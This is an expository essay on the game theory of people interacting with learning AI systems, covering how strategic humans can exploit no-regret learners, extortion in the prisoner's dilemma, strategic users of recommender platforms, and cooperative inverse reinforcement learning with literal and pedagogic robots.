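*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) studies situations where each player's policy is a best response to their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens in play. The beliefs can be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently, because nobody ever does. For example, the machine at the Nash point believes that the person will choose −0.2 whatever it does. She does choose −0.2 every time, so the machine never sees evidence against this belief. The AI that always defected against tit-for-tat was stuck in the same way, because its data never included the cooperation it could have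 had.

The same kind of false belief can fit what the machine observes at quite different resting points. When the person leads, the machine sees *h* stay at 0.2, concludes that she always plays 0.2 and copies her, and its forecast is again perfect. Knowing that an AI treats people as fixed is therefore not enough to predict where play will settle. That also depends on how the person explores and how quickly each side reacts.

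Random variation in the machine's number lets the machine learn the person's response only if its model can represent that response. Suppose the number wobbles at random around its intended value, and the person has time to respond to each wobble. In the records, *h* now rises by a third of a unit for every unit that *m* rises. A machine that can fit a line to its data will discover this, but one whose designers allowed only for a constant *h* plus noise will fit the average of *h* and treat the rest as randomness. When it copies that average, it ends up at −0.2 again.

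Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, give a general account of such cases. Each player has a set of possible models of the world, which may not include the true one. In equilibrium, the player believes whichever of these models come closest to the data that their own policy generates, and acts optimally on that belief. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. Unlike a self-confirming belief, which has to match what the player sees, a Berk–Nash belief only has to fit at least as well as the other available models, so it can visibly contradict the data. More data won't help, because the learner already has the best answer its assumptions allow, and improving on it requires a wider set of models.

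*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes an assistive robot that estimates a person's goals as they move and adapts its help accordingly. Ten people performed a tracking task with it, alternating between a minute of active effort and a minute of passivity. The robot's estimate of how much a person cared about accuracy rose to a plateau within about 15 seconds of active work and fell quickly when the person went passive. The paper calls the stable patterns that emerged "apparent Nash equilibria" because they are equilibria according to the robot's model of the person. If that model is wrong, the person may still gain by changing what they do, even though the robot's estimates have settled.

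## What a strategic person can gain from an AI that learns this way

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each decides whether to swerve or go straight without knowing what the other will do. Suppose a person and an AI play it 100 times for the payoffs below, where the AI's payoff is listed first.

| | Person swerves | Person goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| AI swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
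| AI goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The AI estimates the probability that the person will go straight as *q*, the share of past rounds in which she did. Its expected payoff is 4(1 − *q*) from going straight and 3(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 3 − 2*q*, from swerving, so it goes straight when *q* is at most one half and swerves otherwise. Its records start with one round in which she went straight and four in which she swerved, and from then on she always goes straight.

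| Round | Straight and swerve counts | AI's estimate of *q* | AI's move | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 0.20 | straight | 0 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | 0.33 | straight | 0 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 0.43 | straight | 0 |
| 4 | 4 and 4 | 0.50 | straight | 0 |
| 5 | 5 and 4 | 0.56 | swerve | 4 |

From the fifth round on, the AI always swerves, because its estimate of *q* only rises. Over 100 rounds she earns 4 × 96 = 384 points and the AI earns 96. Mutual swerving would have given them 300 each, but this AI would never have settled on it. If she had swerved every time, the AI would have gone straight every time, and she would have earned 100 points while it earned 400.

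Her plan requires some patience. In a game with no fixed end, four crashes followed by 4 points a round beat a steady 1 point a round only if 4δ⁴ is greater than 1, so her discount factor δ must be above about 0.71. The plan also fails if the AI has committed to going straight, since she then gets nothing until she swerves.

Her losses from crashes may also be too large. If each crash took more than 71 points from her, four would outweigh everything she gained over 100 rounds. But a naive AI is easier to push around when it has a lot to lose from conflict. If a crash gave the AI −4 instead of 0, it would go straight only when *q* was at most one sixth, so it would give way in the first round.

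### How a bad outcome can leave no regret

By the usual measure of learning, the AI in this game did almost perfectly. Write *a*_t for its move in round *t*, *h*_t for the person's move, and *r* for the AI's payoff. Its external regret after *T* rounds is

max over *a* of Σ r(a, h_t) − Σ r(a_t, h_t),

which is how much more the best single action would have earned against the moves the person actually made. Here the best single action was to swerve every time, for 100 points. The AI earned 96, so its external regret is 4, or 0.04 a round.

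The comparison holds her 100 moves fixed, so it leaves out what she would have done if the AI had refused to give way. If she would have given up after ten crashes, an AI that always went straight would have earned 360.

A learning algorithm is no-regret if its external regret per round shrinks to zero in long games, however the other player behaves. The AI in the chicken game does not quite qualify, because its moves are predictable. Hartline (2026) proves in a review of the field, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, that no deterministic rule can qualify. An opponent who predicts each move can make that move worth 0 and every other move worth 1, so the learner earns nothing, while some fixed action would have earned at least half a point a round on average.

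Practical no-regret algorithms therefore randomize their choices. One of them, exponential weights (also called multiplicative weights or Hedge), gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with the total payoff the action would have earned so far. With *k* actions, *n* rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, its regret per round is at most 2√(ln *k*/*n*).

### What the person can count on

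The Stackelberg value of a game, *V*, is the most the person could get per round by committing first to a mix of actions. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that she can get arbitrarily close to *V* per round against any no-regret learner if the game is long enough and none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated (never better than some mix of its other actions).

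She does this by playing her Stackelberg mix in every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply she wants is the AI's only best response. Any other reply adds to the AI's regret, so the share of rounds in which a no-regret AI deviates must shrink toward zero. She doesn't need to know which algorithm it uses. In the chicken game, *V* is 4, which she gets by committing to go straight, and she averaged 3.84.

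Deng and colleagues show that *V* is also the most she can get in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, and in games where the AI has only two actions. When the AI has three or more actions, she can earn more against many standard algorithms.

### How to earn more than the Stackelberg value

The vulnerable algorithms are mean-based, meaning they rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is well behind that of the best action. Exponential weights and several other popular no-regret algorithms are mean-based. Deng and colleagues demonstrate the weakness with the game below. The person's payoff comes first this time, and 0.1 stands in for a small number that, in their version, shrinks as the game gets longer.

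| | AI plays Left | AI plays Middle | AI plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Person plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategic person does well only when she plays Bottom and the AI plays Right. She can't get this outcome by committing to Bottom, because the AI would reply with Middle. If she plays Bottom no more than half the time, she averages 0 at best, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

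Over 1,000 rounds, she can instead play Top for the first half and Bottom for the second. Assume for simplicity that the AI always plays the action with the highest running total.

| Rounds | Person plays | AI plays | AI's totals at the end (Left, Middle, Right) | Person earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

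Middle would have earned the AI a point in each of the last 450 rounds. But Middle's total still includes the losses from the first half, so the AI keeps playing Right until the end. She averages 0.9 a round in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0.

The AI's total is 0, and no single action would have earned it more against her moves. Its external regret is therefore zero, so an engineer who monitored regret would see nothing wrong.

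Swap regret, a stricter measure, does reveal the problem. It is the most the AI could have gained by choosing a substitute for each action and playing it every time in that action's place. If the AI had played Middle every time it played Right, it would have earned 450 more, so its swap regret is 450.

An algorithm with no swap regret in effect keeps a separate record for each action it plays. Hartline explains that, in the example, the record for Right is empty when the AI first moves to Right, and then includes only rounds in which the person played Bottom. Middle therefore looks better almost at once, so the AI switches to it and the person gets −2.

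Deng and colleagues prove that no one can earn more than *V* per round in the long run against a learner with no swap regret. This holds because, if we group the rounds by the AI's action, the action in each group must be close to a best response to the mix the person played in those rounds, so she can't average much more than *V* in any group. When the AI has only two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret, so she can't beat *V* then either.

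In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022), Mansour, Mohri and colleagues show that the protection also requires low swap regret. For any algorithm that can end up with swap regret *R*, they construct a game in which the other player earns *R*/2 more than the Stackelberg total.

Low swap regret doesn't help the AI in the chicken game, though. The Stackelberg value there is 4, the highest payoff in the table, so an AI with no swap regret still learns to swerve. It isn't misled about what the person is doing now, but it doesn't account for what she would do if it didn't swerve.

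The protection can also take a long time to arrive. In an example from Hartline, the AI earns a tiny amount ε by choosing Right, and the person earns 1 if it chooses Left. The person's Stackelberg value is 0, but an AI with a regret of ε per round could choose Left every round. If ε is 0.01 and the AI runs exponential weights tuned for payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound given above takes about 28,000 rounds to fall to 0.01.

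### Several AIs, private information and hard computations

The guarantee of *V* can fail when the person faces more than one learning AI. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two AIs can follow either of two conventions without regret. One convention gives the person 1 and the other gives her 0. The AIs settle on the one that gives her 0, and she can't influence them because she has only one action. D'Andrea proves that she can still secure a lower amount, which he calls the correlated Stackelberg value. This value allows for the AIs coordinating in the way that is worst for her.

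Private information makes it harder to protect the AI. An AI that buys for clients may know what an item is worth to each client when the seller does not. Hartline reports a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues that a seller facing a mean-based buyer of this kind can extract the buyer's full surplus, which is more than the seller would earn from the best fixed price.

Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each possible valuation is not enough to fix this. They define a stronger condition, based on polytope swap regret, that does prevent the seller from earning more than the Stackelberg value. It applies to the buyer's complete plan, which specifies an action for every valuation. Their algorithm takes longer as the number of plans grows, and three actions and ten valuations give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, plans.

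*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) explains that when a learner with limited money has to choose between spending now and saving for later, no algorithm can guarantee low regret against every sequence of moves. An algorithm can still guarantee low regret against an opponent who plays the same way throughout.

Even someone who knows the AI's algorithm exactly may be unable to work out how best to exploit it. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a plan that comes within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved this for multiplicative weights, and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends it to a broad class of mean-based learners. This is a worst-case result about games whose number of actions can grow with the number of rounds. A person can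 still find a profitable plan in a small game, as the example with three actions shows.

Zero-sum games are easier to plan for, but there is less to win. The person cannot average more than *V* in the long run, so any surplus is temporary. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) constructs strategies that collect such a surplus from a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. If the AI's learning rate is η, the total surplus over *T* rounds is the larger of 1/η and η*T*, up to constants that depend on the game. If the AI chooses η to minimize this, the surplus grows like √*T*, which over 10,000 rounds is on the order of 100 points, or a hundredth of a point per round.

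### Counting how the person would have reacted

External regret and swap regret both take the person's moves as given. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that the comparison then describes an impossible situation, in which the other player reacts to the AI's real moves while the AI secretly makes different ones. They propose policy regret instead. If *h*_t(*a*) is the move the person would have made in round *t* had the AI played *a* from the start, policy regret is

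max over *a* of Σ r(a, h_t(a)) − Σ r(a_t, h_t).

The AI that always defected against tit-for-tat shows the difference between external regret and policy regret. It earned 24 points over twenty rounds, without discounting. Constant cooperation would have earned only 3 against the moves the person actually made, so the AI's external regret is zero. But if the AI had cooperated from the start, the person would have cooperated too, and the AI would have earned 60, so its policy regret is 36.

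A player can also have zero policy regret but high external regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the player gets ½ for repeating the action it took in the last two rounds, 1 for switching after two rounds of the same action, and 0 whenever its last two actions differ. A player who never switches earns ½ a round and could not do better on average, so its policy regret is zero. But switching in any given round would have earned 1, so its external regret is ½ a round.

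They use this environment to argue that a player cannot keep both regrets low, which is too strong a conclusion for the payoffs as described. A player who repeats the pattern A, A, B, B also averages ½ and has no regret of either kind. But an AI that tries to reduce its external regret by continually looking for a better action can still do badly here, because it loses the next round's payoff every time it switches.

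Arora and Dinitz also show that low external regret implies low policy regret if both players use no-regret algorithms whose behaviour barely changes when the last few moves change. Multiplicative weights meets this condition, but a person playing tit-for-tat does not, because a single defection by the AI switches her next move from cooperation to defection.

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against everyone. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an opponent who permanently punishes one particular first move. A customer who never returns after a bad first offer behaves this way, and the AI can't know in advance which offer will drive her away. If the person's reactions depend only on the last few rounds, policy regret per round can shrink to zero, provided the AI repeats each action long enough to see how the person responds.

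### Reputation

So far, the person has profited because the AI learns mechanically. She can also lead an opponent who reasons correctly about her, as long as the opponent isn't sure what kind of person she is. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) study a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and has seen all the earlier rounds. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that she always plays the one action she would most like to commit to. Levine and Fudenberg prove that if she is patient enough, her payoff in every Nash equilibrium is close to the Stackelberg payoff or higher.

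Suppose, for example, that her opponents in Chicken initially believe there is a 1 per cent chance that she always goes straight. An opponent goes straight only if they think she is at most 50 per cent likely to go straight in that round. If she does, they crash, and Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that she is the stubborn type. Six doublings raise it from 1 per cent to 64 per cent, and once it is above 50 per cent every opponent swerves. If she keeps going straight, she therefore crashes at most six times, even if she is only imitating a stubborn player.

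An AI that tries to maximize its payoff from each interaction separately, using a log of past ones, is in the same position as these opponents. A better model of the person would not help, because the AI's beliefs are reasonable throughout. A patient AI might accept more crashes in the hope of changing the person's behaviour, but the theorem does not cover that case.

She also needs a chance to show how she would act. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modifying when the players don't move simultaneously, because different strategies may then look the same. For example, a customer who would walk away from a bad offer can't show this until she receives one.

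An AI service could also build a reputation, because it interacts with far more people than any one user does with AIs, and users read about how it behaves. But a naive AI has no reason to give up short-term gains to build one, because it assumes that its behavior won't change how people act.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the Stackelberg value is only 1, because the AI's best reply to any fixed mix of moves is to defect. A strategic person can do better by committing to a rule that reacts to the AI's moves.

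In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) discovered rules that let one player fix the ratio between the two players' gains. A player's gain here is their average payoff minus 1, because each player can get at least 1 by defecting. The rule below makes the person's gain three times the AI's, whatever the AI does.

| Last round | Person's payoff | AI's payoff | Chance that she cooperates next |
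|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 |
| Only she cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Only the AI cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Press and Dyson prove this with determinants, but there is a shorter argument. We can score her last move as 1 if she cooperated and 0 if she defected, then subtract that score from her chance of cooperating next. The four results are −4/26, −13/26, 7/26 and 0. Each equals her gain in that round minus three times the AI's gain, all divided by 26. In a long game, she must start cooperating about as often as she stops, so these differences average out to zero. Her average gain must then be three times the AI's.

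The AI's choices still affect the total payoff. If it always defects, both players end up averaging 1 per round. If it always cooperates, the person cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so she averages 3.73 and the AI averages 1.91. Always cooperating is the AI's best response, although it would average 3 if she always cooperated too.

A strategic person can gain even if the AI never works out her rule. Press and Dyson simulated a player who made small changes to its own strategy and kept those that raised its long-run score, against an extortioner demanding a fivefold share. In all ten runs they plot, the player ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. They haven't proved that this always happens.

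Different naive AIs are vulnerable to different plans. An AI that learns by comparing running totals can't be extorted in this way, because each time it cooperates it adds at least a point to its external regret, so a no-regret AI almost stops cooperating. For the same reason, it also fails to cooperate with someone who plays tit-for-tat. Extortion works on a more sophisticated AI that has learned that its cooperation affects what the person does later.

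Press and Dyson claim that only a player with a theory of mind can do better, meaning one that realises its opponent can change her strategy in response to what it does. Such a player can refuse to cooperate until she lowers her demand. They compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other rejects it. They add that refusing is useless if she has set her rule and will not revisit it.

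The claim is too strong in one respect. An AI that follows a fixed rule of refusing unequal deals puts the same pressure on her without reasoning about her, because its designers can do that reasoning in advance. The pressure requires only that the AI's policy withholds cooperation and that she is there to notice.

*The Art of War* reviews later work on evolution, which found that these strategies are generally unstable in populations unless players can identify their opponents and adjust to them. An extortioner does badly against another extortioner. A person who uses such a strategy only on an AI avoids this problem, as long as she knows when she is dealing with one.

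### How much of this a person could do

The theorems assume that the person knows the AI's payoffs and, in many cases, a good deal about how it learns. People rarely know either. The payoffs of a recommender system or a pricing algorithm are usually a trade secret and may change without notice.

Getting close to the Stackelberg value requires the least knowledge. A person can do it against any no-regret learner, and she can find a good commitment by trial and error. Participants in experiments by Chasnov and colleagues came close to leading a fast machine without being able to see its moves. She does need to be willing to keep to her commitment while it still lowers her payoff.

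Earning more than that takes planning that few people would attempt. In the game with three actions, she had to play 550 rounds before earning anything. She also had to know roughly when the game would end. After round 1,000, Left is 450 points behind. Playing Top closes that gap by only 0.1 points a round, so she would need 4,500 rounds of it to make Left attractive to the AI again, losing 2 points each round because the AI would be playing Right. If the AI gave less weight to old data, the losses that kept it from playing Middle would count for less, and the plan would stop working.

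*Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) reflects this need for information by giving the player who tries to exploit the learner advice about its algorithm. The paper studies how to turn that advice into a good strategy efficiently. A firm that trades with an AI every second could gather such information, but a passenger who books two rides a week could not.

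Many of the guarantees are also weak for short games. With three actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the regret bound for exponential weights is about 0.21 a round after 100 rounds, or a fifth of the payoff range, and 0.02 after 10,000. A hundred rounds is a long relationship for most people. The AI may learn faster than the bound requires, but that isn't guaranteed.

Extortion also needs a long game, because its fixed ratio holds only on average. It also depends on the AI learning that cooperating raises its own payoff. People in that position do not always learn this. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports an experiment in which some never became more cooperative, even in long games.

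The AI's history matters as much as the length of the game. Four crashes were enough in the chicken game because the AI had seen only five earlier rounds. If it had seen 1,000 rounds of going straight and 4,000 of swerving, the same proportions, she would have needed 3,001 crashes to make it swerve.

A crowd could cause those crashes if the AI learned from everyone's behaviour together, but most of the drivers who crashed would not benefit. Each early driver who goes straight gets 0 instead of the 1 they would get by swerving, while those who play after the AI has learned to give way get 4 points a round. Someone who plays only once has no reason to go straight before then, even if every driver understands exactly how the AI learns.

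## When a person's strategic behaviour helps the AI and when it misleads it

The person who kept going straight in the game of chicken did well at the AI's expense. Often, though, the person's and the AI's interests overlap more. A viewer who ignores some videos so that a platform will show her better ones is also exploiting how an algorithm learns, but the platform may gain too, because she will watch more. Cen and colleagues use a repeated game to work out when both sides gain and how strategic behaviour affects the platform's data.

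### How the platform learns

Before the first round, the platform commits to a set of user models and an algorithm. Each user model gives a probability for every response to every recommendation. The platform keeps a weight on each model, its current probability that the model is right, and the algorithm turns these weights into recommendations. In each round the platform recommends something, *Z*, the user responds with *B*, and both receive a payoff. The platform then updates by Bayes' rule:

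new weight of model *i* ∝ old weight of model *i* × P_i(*B* | *Z*).

The platform learns about the user as a naive agent would, because each of its user models is a fixed rule that maps recommendations to responses. It does so even though it commits first, which would normally make it the leader.

The user knows the platform's algorithm and its set of models. A naive user, in Cen and colleagues' narrow sense, chooses whatever gives her the highest immediate payoff. A strategic user works out what the platform's beliefs would become under each policy she could follow. She then picks the policy with the highest long-run payoff, after subtracting a penalty for the effort of departing from naive behaviour. If a policy could lead to several different beliefs, she assumes the one that is worst for her. In many cases the platform settles on the model that best fits the data it generates, which is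 a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

By waiting months before it uses a user's clicks, the platform can discourage an impatient user from clicking strategically, but not one who cares only about the long run.

### Horror films and comedies

Cen and colleagues illustrate this with a film platform. The numbers here are made up to fit their example and exclude the random recommendations that their platform occasionally makes to explore.

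Suppose there are ten horror films and ten comedies, and the user likes eight of the horror films and two of the comedies. She gets 1 point for clicking on a film she likes and loses 1 for clicking on one she dislikes. The platform gets 1 point for any click. It has three user models: "horror only", "comedy only" and "anything". Under each model, the user clicks on 80 per cent of films of the right kind and never on the others.

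If she is naive, she clicks on everything she likes. Her first click on a comedy reduces the weight of "horror only" to zero, because that model gives such a click zero probability, and the weight stays at zero whatever she does later. Her first click on a horror film does the same to "comedy only". Only the "anything" model is left, so the platform recommends all twenty films equally often. She clicks on ten of the twenty, and both sides earn an average of 0.5 a round.

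If she is strategic, she never clicks on a comedy. Ignoring a comedy has probability 1 under "horror only" and 0.2 under "anything", so each ignored comedy multiplies the odds in favour of "horror only" by five. After three, even odds become 125 to 1. Soon the platform shows her only horror, she clicks on eight films in ten, and she and the platform each earn 0.8.

| | She clicks on everything she likes | She skips the comedies |
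|---|---|---|
| Model the platform settles on | anything | horror only |
| What it recommends | half horror, half comedy | horror |
| Her payoff per round | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Platform's payoff per round | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Share of comedies clicked in the log | 0.2 | 0 |

The strategic user gives up two comedies, but after that she needs almost no effort, because on a feed of horror films she clicks on what she would have clicked on anyway. Exploration changes little, since she would still earn 0.78 if one recommendation in twenty were random.

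### When the platform gains

The platform's gain here follows from the payoffs. The platform earns a point for every click, while the user loses one for clicking on something she dislikes, so its payoff is never lower than hers. A naive user clicks only on films she likes, which makes the two payoffs equal. A strategic user earns at least as much as a naive one, or she would have stayed naive. So the platform earns at least as much from the strategic user as from the naive one.

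Cen and colleagues prove the same for any game in which the two sides' payoffs are identical, and for games in which the payoffs are equal in size but can have opposite signs, depending on the recommendation. Their proof assumes that each recommendation has a single best immediate response, and it compares naive and strategic users of the same algorithm. It does not rule out harm to a platform whose loss is the user's gain.

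The user also has to understand the platform. Cen and colleagues assume that she understands it perfectly, and they write that the effects they discuss would only get worse if she didn't. That seems right for the harmful effects, but misunderstanding the platform undercuts the helpful one. Suppose she wrongly thinks the platform sorts users by genre. She skips the comedies and her feed doesn't change, so both sides earn 0.4 instead of 0.5.

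*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models users who act for each other's benefit by distorting their ratings to change what a recommender system shows to others. In the model, users have an incentive to do this, and nobody ends up worse off.

### Why the data mislead

The same clicks that improve her feed leave a false record of her tastes. She never clicks on comedies in the log, so if the platform used it to forecast her response to an all-comedy feed, it would predict a click rate of 0. But she skipped comedies only to keep them from crowding out the horror films. If the feed stayed the same whatever she did, she would have no reason to skip the two comedies she likes. She would click on both, at a rate of 0.2, just as a naive user would.

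The forecast can even get the direction of a change wrong. Cen and colleagues consider a platform that plans to show less of the content it has flagged as toxic. Suppose a user likes three of four horror films and two of four comedies. She currently skips the comedies, and she and the platform each earn 0.75. Suppose also that the flagged films are the three horror films she likes and the two comedies she dislikes, and that the platform almost stops showing them. A horror feed would then be almost entirely the one horror film she dislikes, while a comedy feed would be almost entirely comedies she likes. She would switch to clicking only on comedies, and she and the platform would each earn nearly 1. The platform, which still treats her as a horror fan, forecasts a slight fall in clicks and may well drop the plan.

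Cen and colleagues show that this problem remains even when the platform's user models are fine enough to approximate any policy the user could follow, and the platform recommends everything at least occasionally. There is always some new algorithm, as close to the current one as you like, and some set of user preferences for which the platform's forecast is badly wrong. If the variance of the platform's payoff stays about the same whatever the user does, the error can be almost as large as the whole range of payoffs that the platform might predict under the new algorithm. A tiny change to the algorithm can cause such a large error because it can make the user switch to a completely different policy.

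This is a worst-case result. It doesn't imply that most changes will go wrong, or show how often real users are near such a tipping point. But a platform can't assume that a change is safe to forecast just because it is small. It can assume this with naive users, for whom Cen and colleagues prove that the forecast error shrinks towards zero as the set of user models gets finer, provided that the new algorithm responds smoothly to the platform's beliefs.

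Platforms sometimes look for a signal that users haven't thought to control. If people are careful about what they like on Facebook, for example, the company could measure how long they pause on each post instead. Cen and colleagues point out that this works only until people find out and start being careful about how they scroll. Cen and colleagues argue that platforms would do better to give people no reason to strategise.

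### When a better model makes things worse

Adding user models normally helps a learner, or at least does no harm. But when the user is strategic, it can lower the platform's payoff by removing the policy that was benefiting both the platform and the user.

For example, suppose she instead likes five of the ten horror films and one of the ten comedies. Under the three existing models, people click on 99 per cent of the films they are supposed to like. A naive user would earn 6/20, or 0.3. A strategic user can still pass for a horror fan by skipping the comedy she likes, and both sides then earn 0.5. The "horror only" model describes her poorly, since she ignores half the horror films, but it fits her better than the other two models do.

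The platform then adds a fourth model, in which people click on half of everything. This fits her behaviour much better, because under it ignoring a horror film is no longer a one-in-a-hundred event. The platform adopts the model and goes back to recommending all twenty films equally. To pass for a horror fan again, she would have to click on more than 85 per cent of the horror films, including many she dislikes, and would get less than 0.15 a round. She does better by clicking on what she likes and getting 0.3. The platform's payoff also drops, from 0.5 to 0.3, even though the new model described her past behaviour more accurately.

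Some other additions to the platform's set of models are harmless. In the original example, adding a model that matched the user's tastes exactly (she likes 80 per cent of horror films and 20 per cent of comedies) would raise her payoff from 0.5 to 0.68 if she were naive, because the platform would recommend four horror films for every comedy. If she were strategic, she could still skip the comedies and get 0.8. So whether adding models helps depends on which ones the platform adds, and a log of strategic behaviour is a poor guide to which would help.

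### Why a person who shares the AI's goal will teach it

The film platform and its user had similar goals. In an assistance game, the person and the AI share one goal, which only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version of this game that treats the person as a player. Earlier work on assistants had modelled the person as part of the environment, which leaves out any reason she might have to teach the AI.

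The standard way for a robot to learn a goal from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the robot observes a person and infers which goal would make her behaviour optimal. This assumes that she acts like an expert working alone, choosing whatever is best for the immediate task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the robot learns this way, the person can often do better by acting differently.

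In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples in a small workshop. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person knows θ, while the robot at first considers every value equally likely. The person first makes two items: two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. An expert would make two staples, for 1.02 points, because one of each is worth only 1. The robot would then infer that θ is between 0 and 0.5, take the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples worth 45.9 points, for a total of 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that θ is 0.5, because an expert would do that only if both items were worth the same. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50 points, for a total of 51. The person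 loses 0.02 points in her own turn but gains 4.1 in the robot's.

Making staples earns a total of 92(1 − θ) points, and making one of each earns 51 whatever θ is. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55), whereas an expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. Averaged over all θ, this raises the score only from 69 points to about 69.3, because most preferences are clear enough for an expert's choice to convey them.

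The robot in this example does not model her as teaching it. It infers that θ is exactly 0.5, which is usually false, but 50 of each is the right output for every θ in the range where she sends that signal. A naive AI can therefore benefit from a strategic person without modelling her strategy, as the film platform did.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn goals. The expert went straight to the most rewarding place on the map and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The simulated teacher took a route that showed the robot more of what was valuable, and its demonstrations did better on every measure. The advantage was greatest when the robot expected people to be fairly good at the task but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration,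 and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between goals that share the same best route.

A person can teach an AI even by doing nothing. In a cooking game in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person sometimes waits, although waiting would waste time if she were alone. She waits because picking up an ingredient would be more likely to give the robot the wrong idea about what she wants to cook.

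### Should the AI assume that it is being taught?

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) proposes building a robot that expects people to teach it, which seems sensible if they do. Such a robot models the person as responding to how robots learn, so it reasons strategically about her, unlike an ordinary learner. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens if the robot's model of the person is wrong.

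A person is literal if she simply does the task and pedagogic if she chooses her actions to inform a literal robot. A literal robot models the person as literal, and a pedagogic robot models her as pedagogic.

In one example, a robot watches someone cross a park and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees her take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she is literal, raises its probability that grass is forbidden to two thirds. A pedagogic robot, which assumes she is teaching, becomes certain that it is forbidden, because a teacher would have used the grass if she could. The pedagogic robot may therefore be certain and wrong if she was in fact literal, whereas the literal robot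 is only less sure than it could be if she was teaching.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Write U(H, R) for the payoff that person and robot share, with 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. A literal robot with a teacher is therefore never worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal person. This gives the literal robot the better worst case, but the pedagogic robot can still be better on average if nearly everyone teaches and it learns much more from them.

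Milli and Dragan tested this with real people's behaviour, using data from an earlier experiment with sixty online participants. Each participant moved around a grid where some tile colours were safe and others cost points, with eight possible combinations of safe and costly colours. In one condition, participants were asked only to score well. In the other, they knew that another person would watch their route, learn from it and then play on a different grid, and they received that person's points as a bonus. Milli and Dragan fed these routes to both robots and checked how often each identified the right combination.

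As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot therefore had no detectable advantage even with the people it was designed for. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, however, it clearly did better than the literal robot.

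Part of the trouble was that people taught in different ways, or not at all. The teaching model was the better description of only 70 per cent of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's barely changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead, so the real participants must have departed from the model in other ways too. They were also teaching another person, with a single demonstration. Someone who works with the same robot for months can see what it has got wrong and may become a more consistent teacher.

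A more accurate model of the person would not necessarily fix this. Milli and Dragan give an example in which an engineer who chose the model that better predicts behaviour would get the one that is worse at inferring goals. Nine people each want one of two things. Three want A and six want B, and a third of each group do something ambiguous that either goal could explain. One model gets these proportions right, while another wrongly puts the proportion at two thirds for the people who want B. The accurate model assigns the observed behaviour four times the probability that the inaccurate one does, but the inaccurate one assigns a higher probability to the people's true goals (0.148 against 0.125). The inaccurate model does better here because the robot treats both goals as equally common when B is more common, and the model's error happens to shift the robot's guesses towards B.

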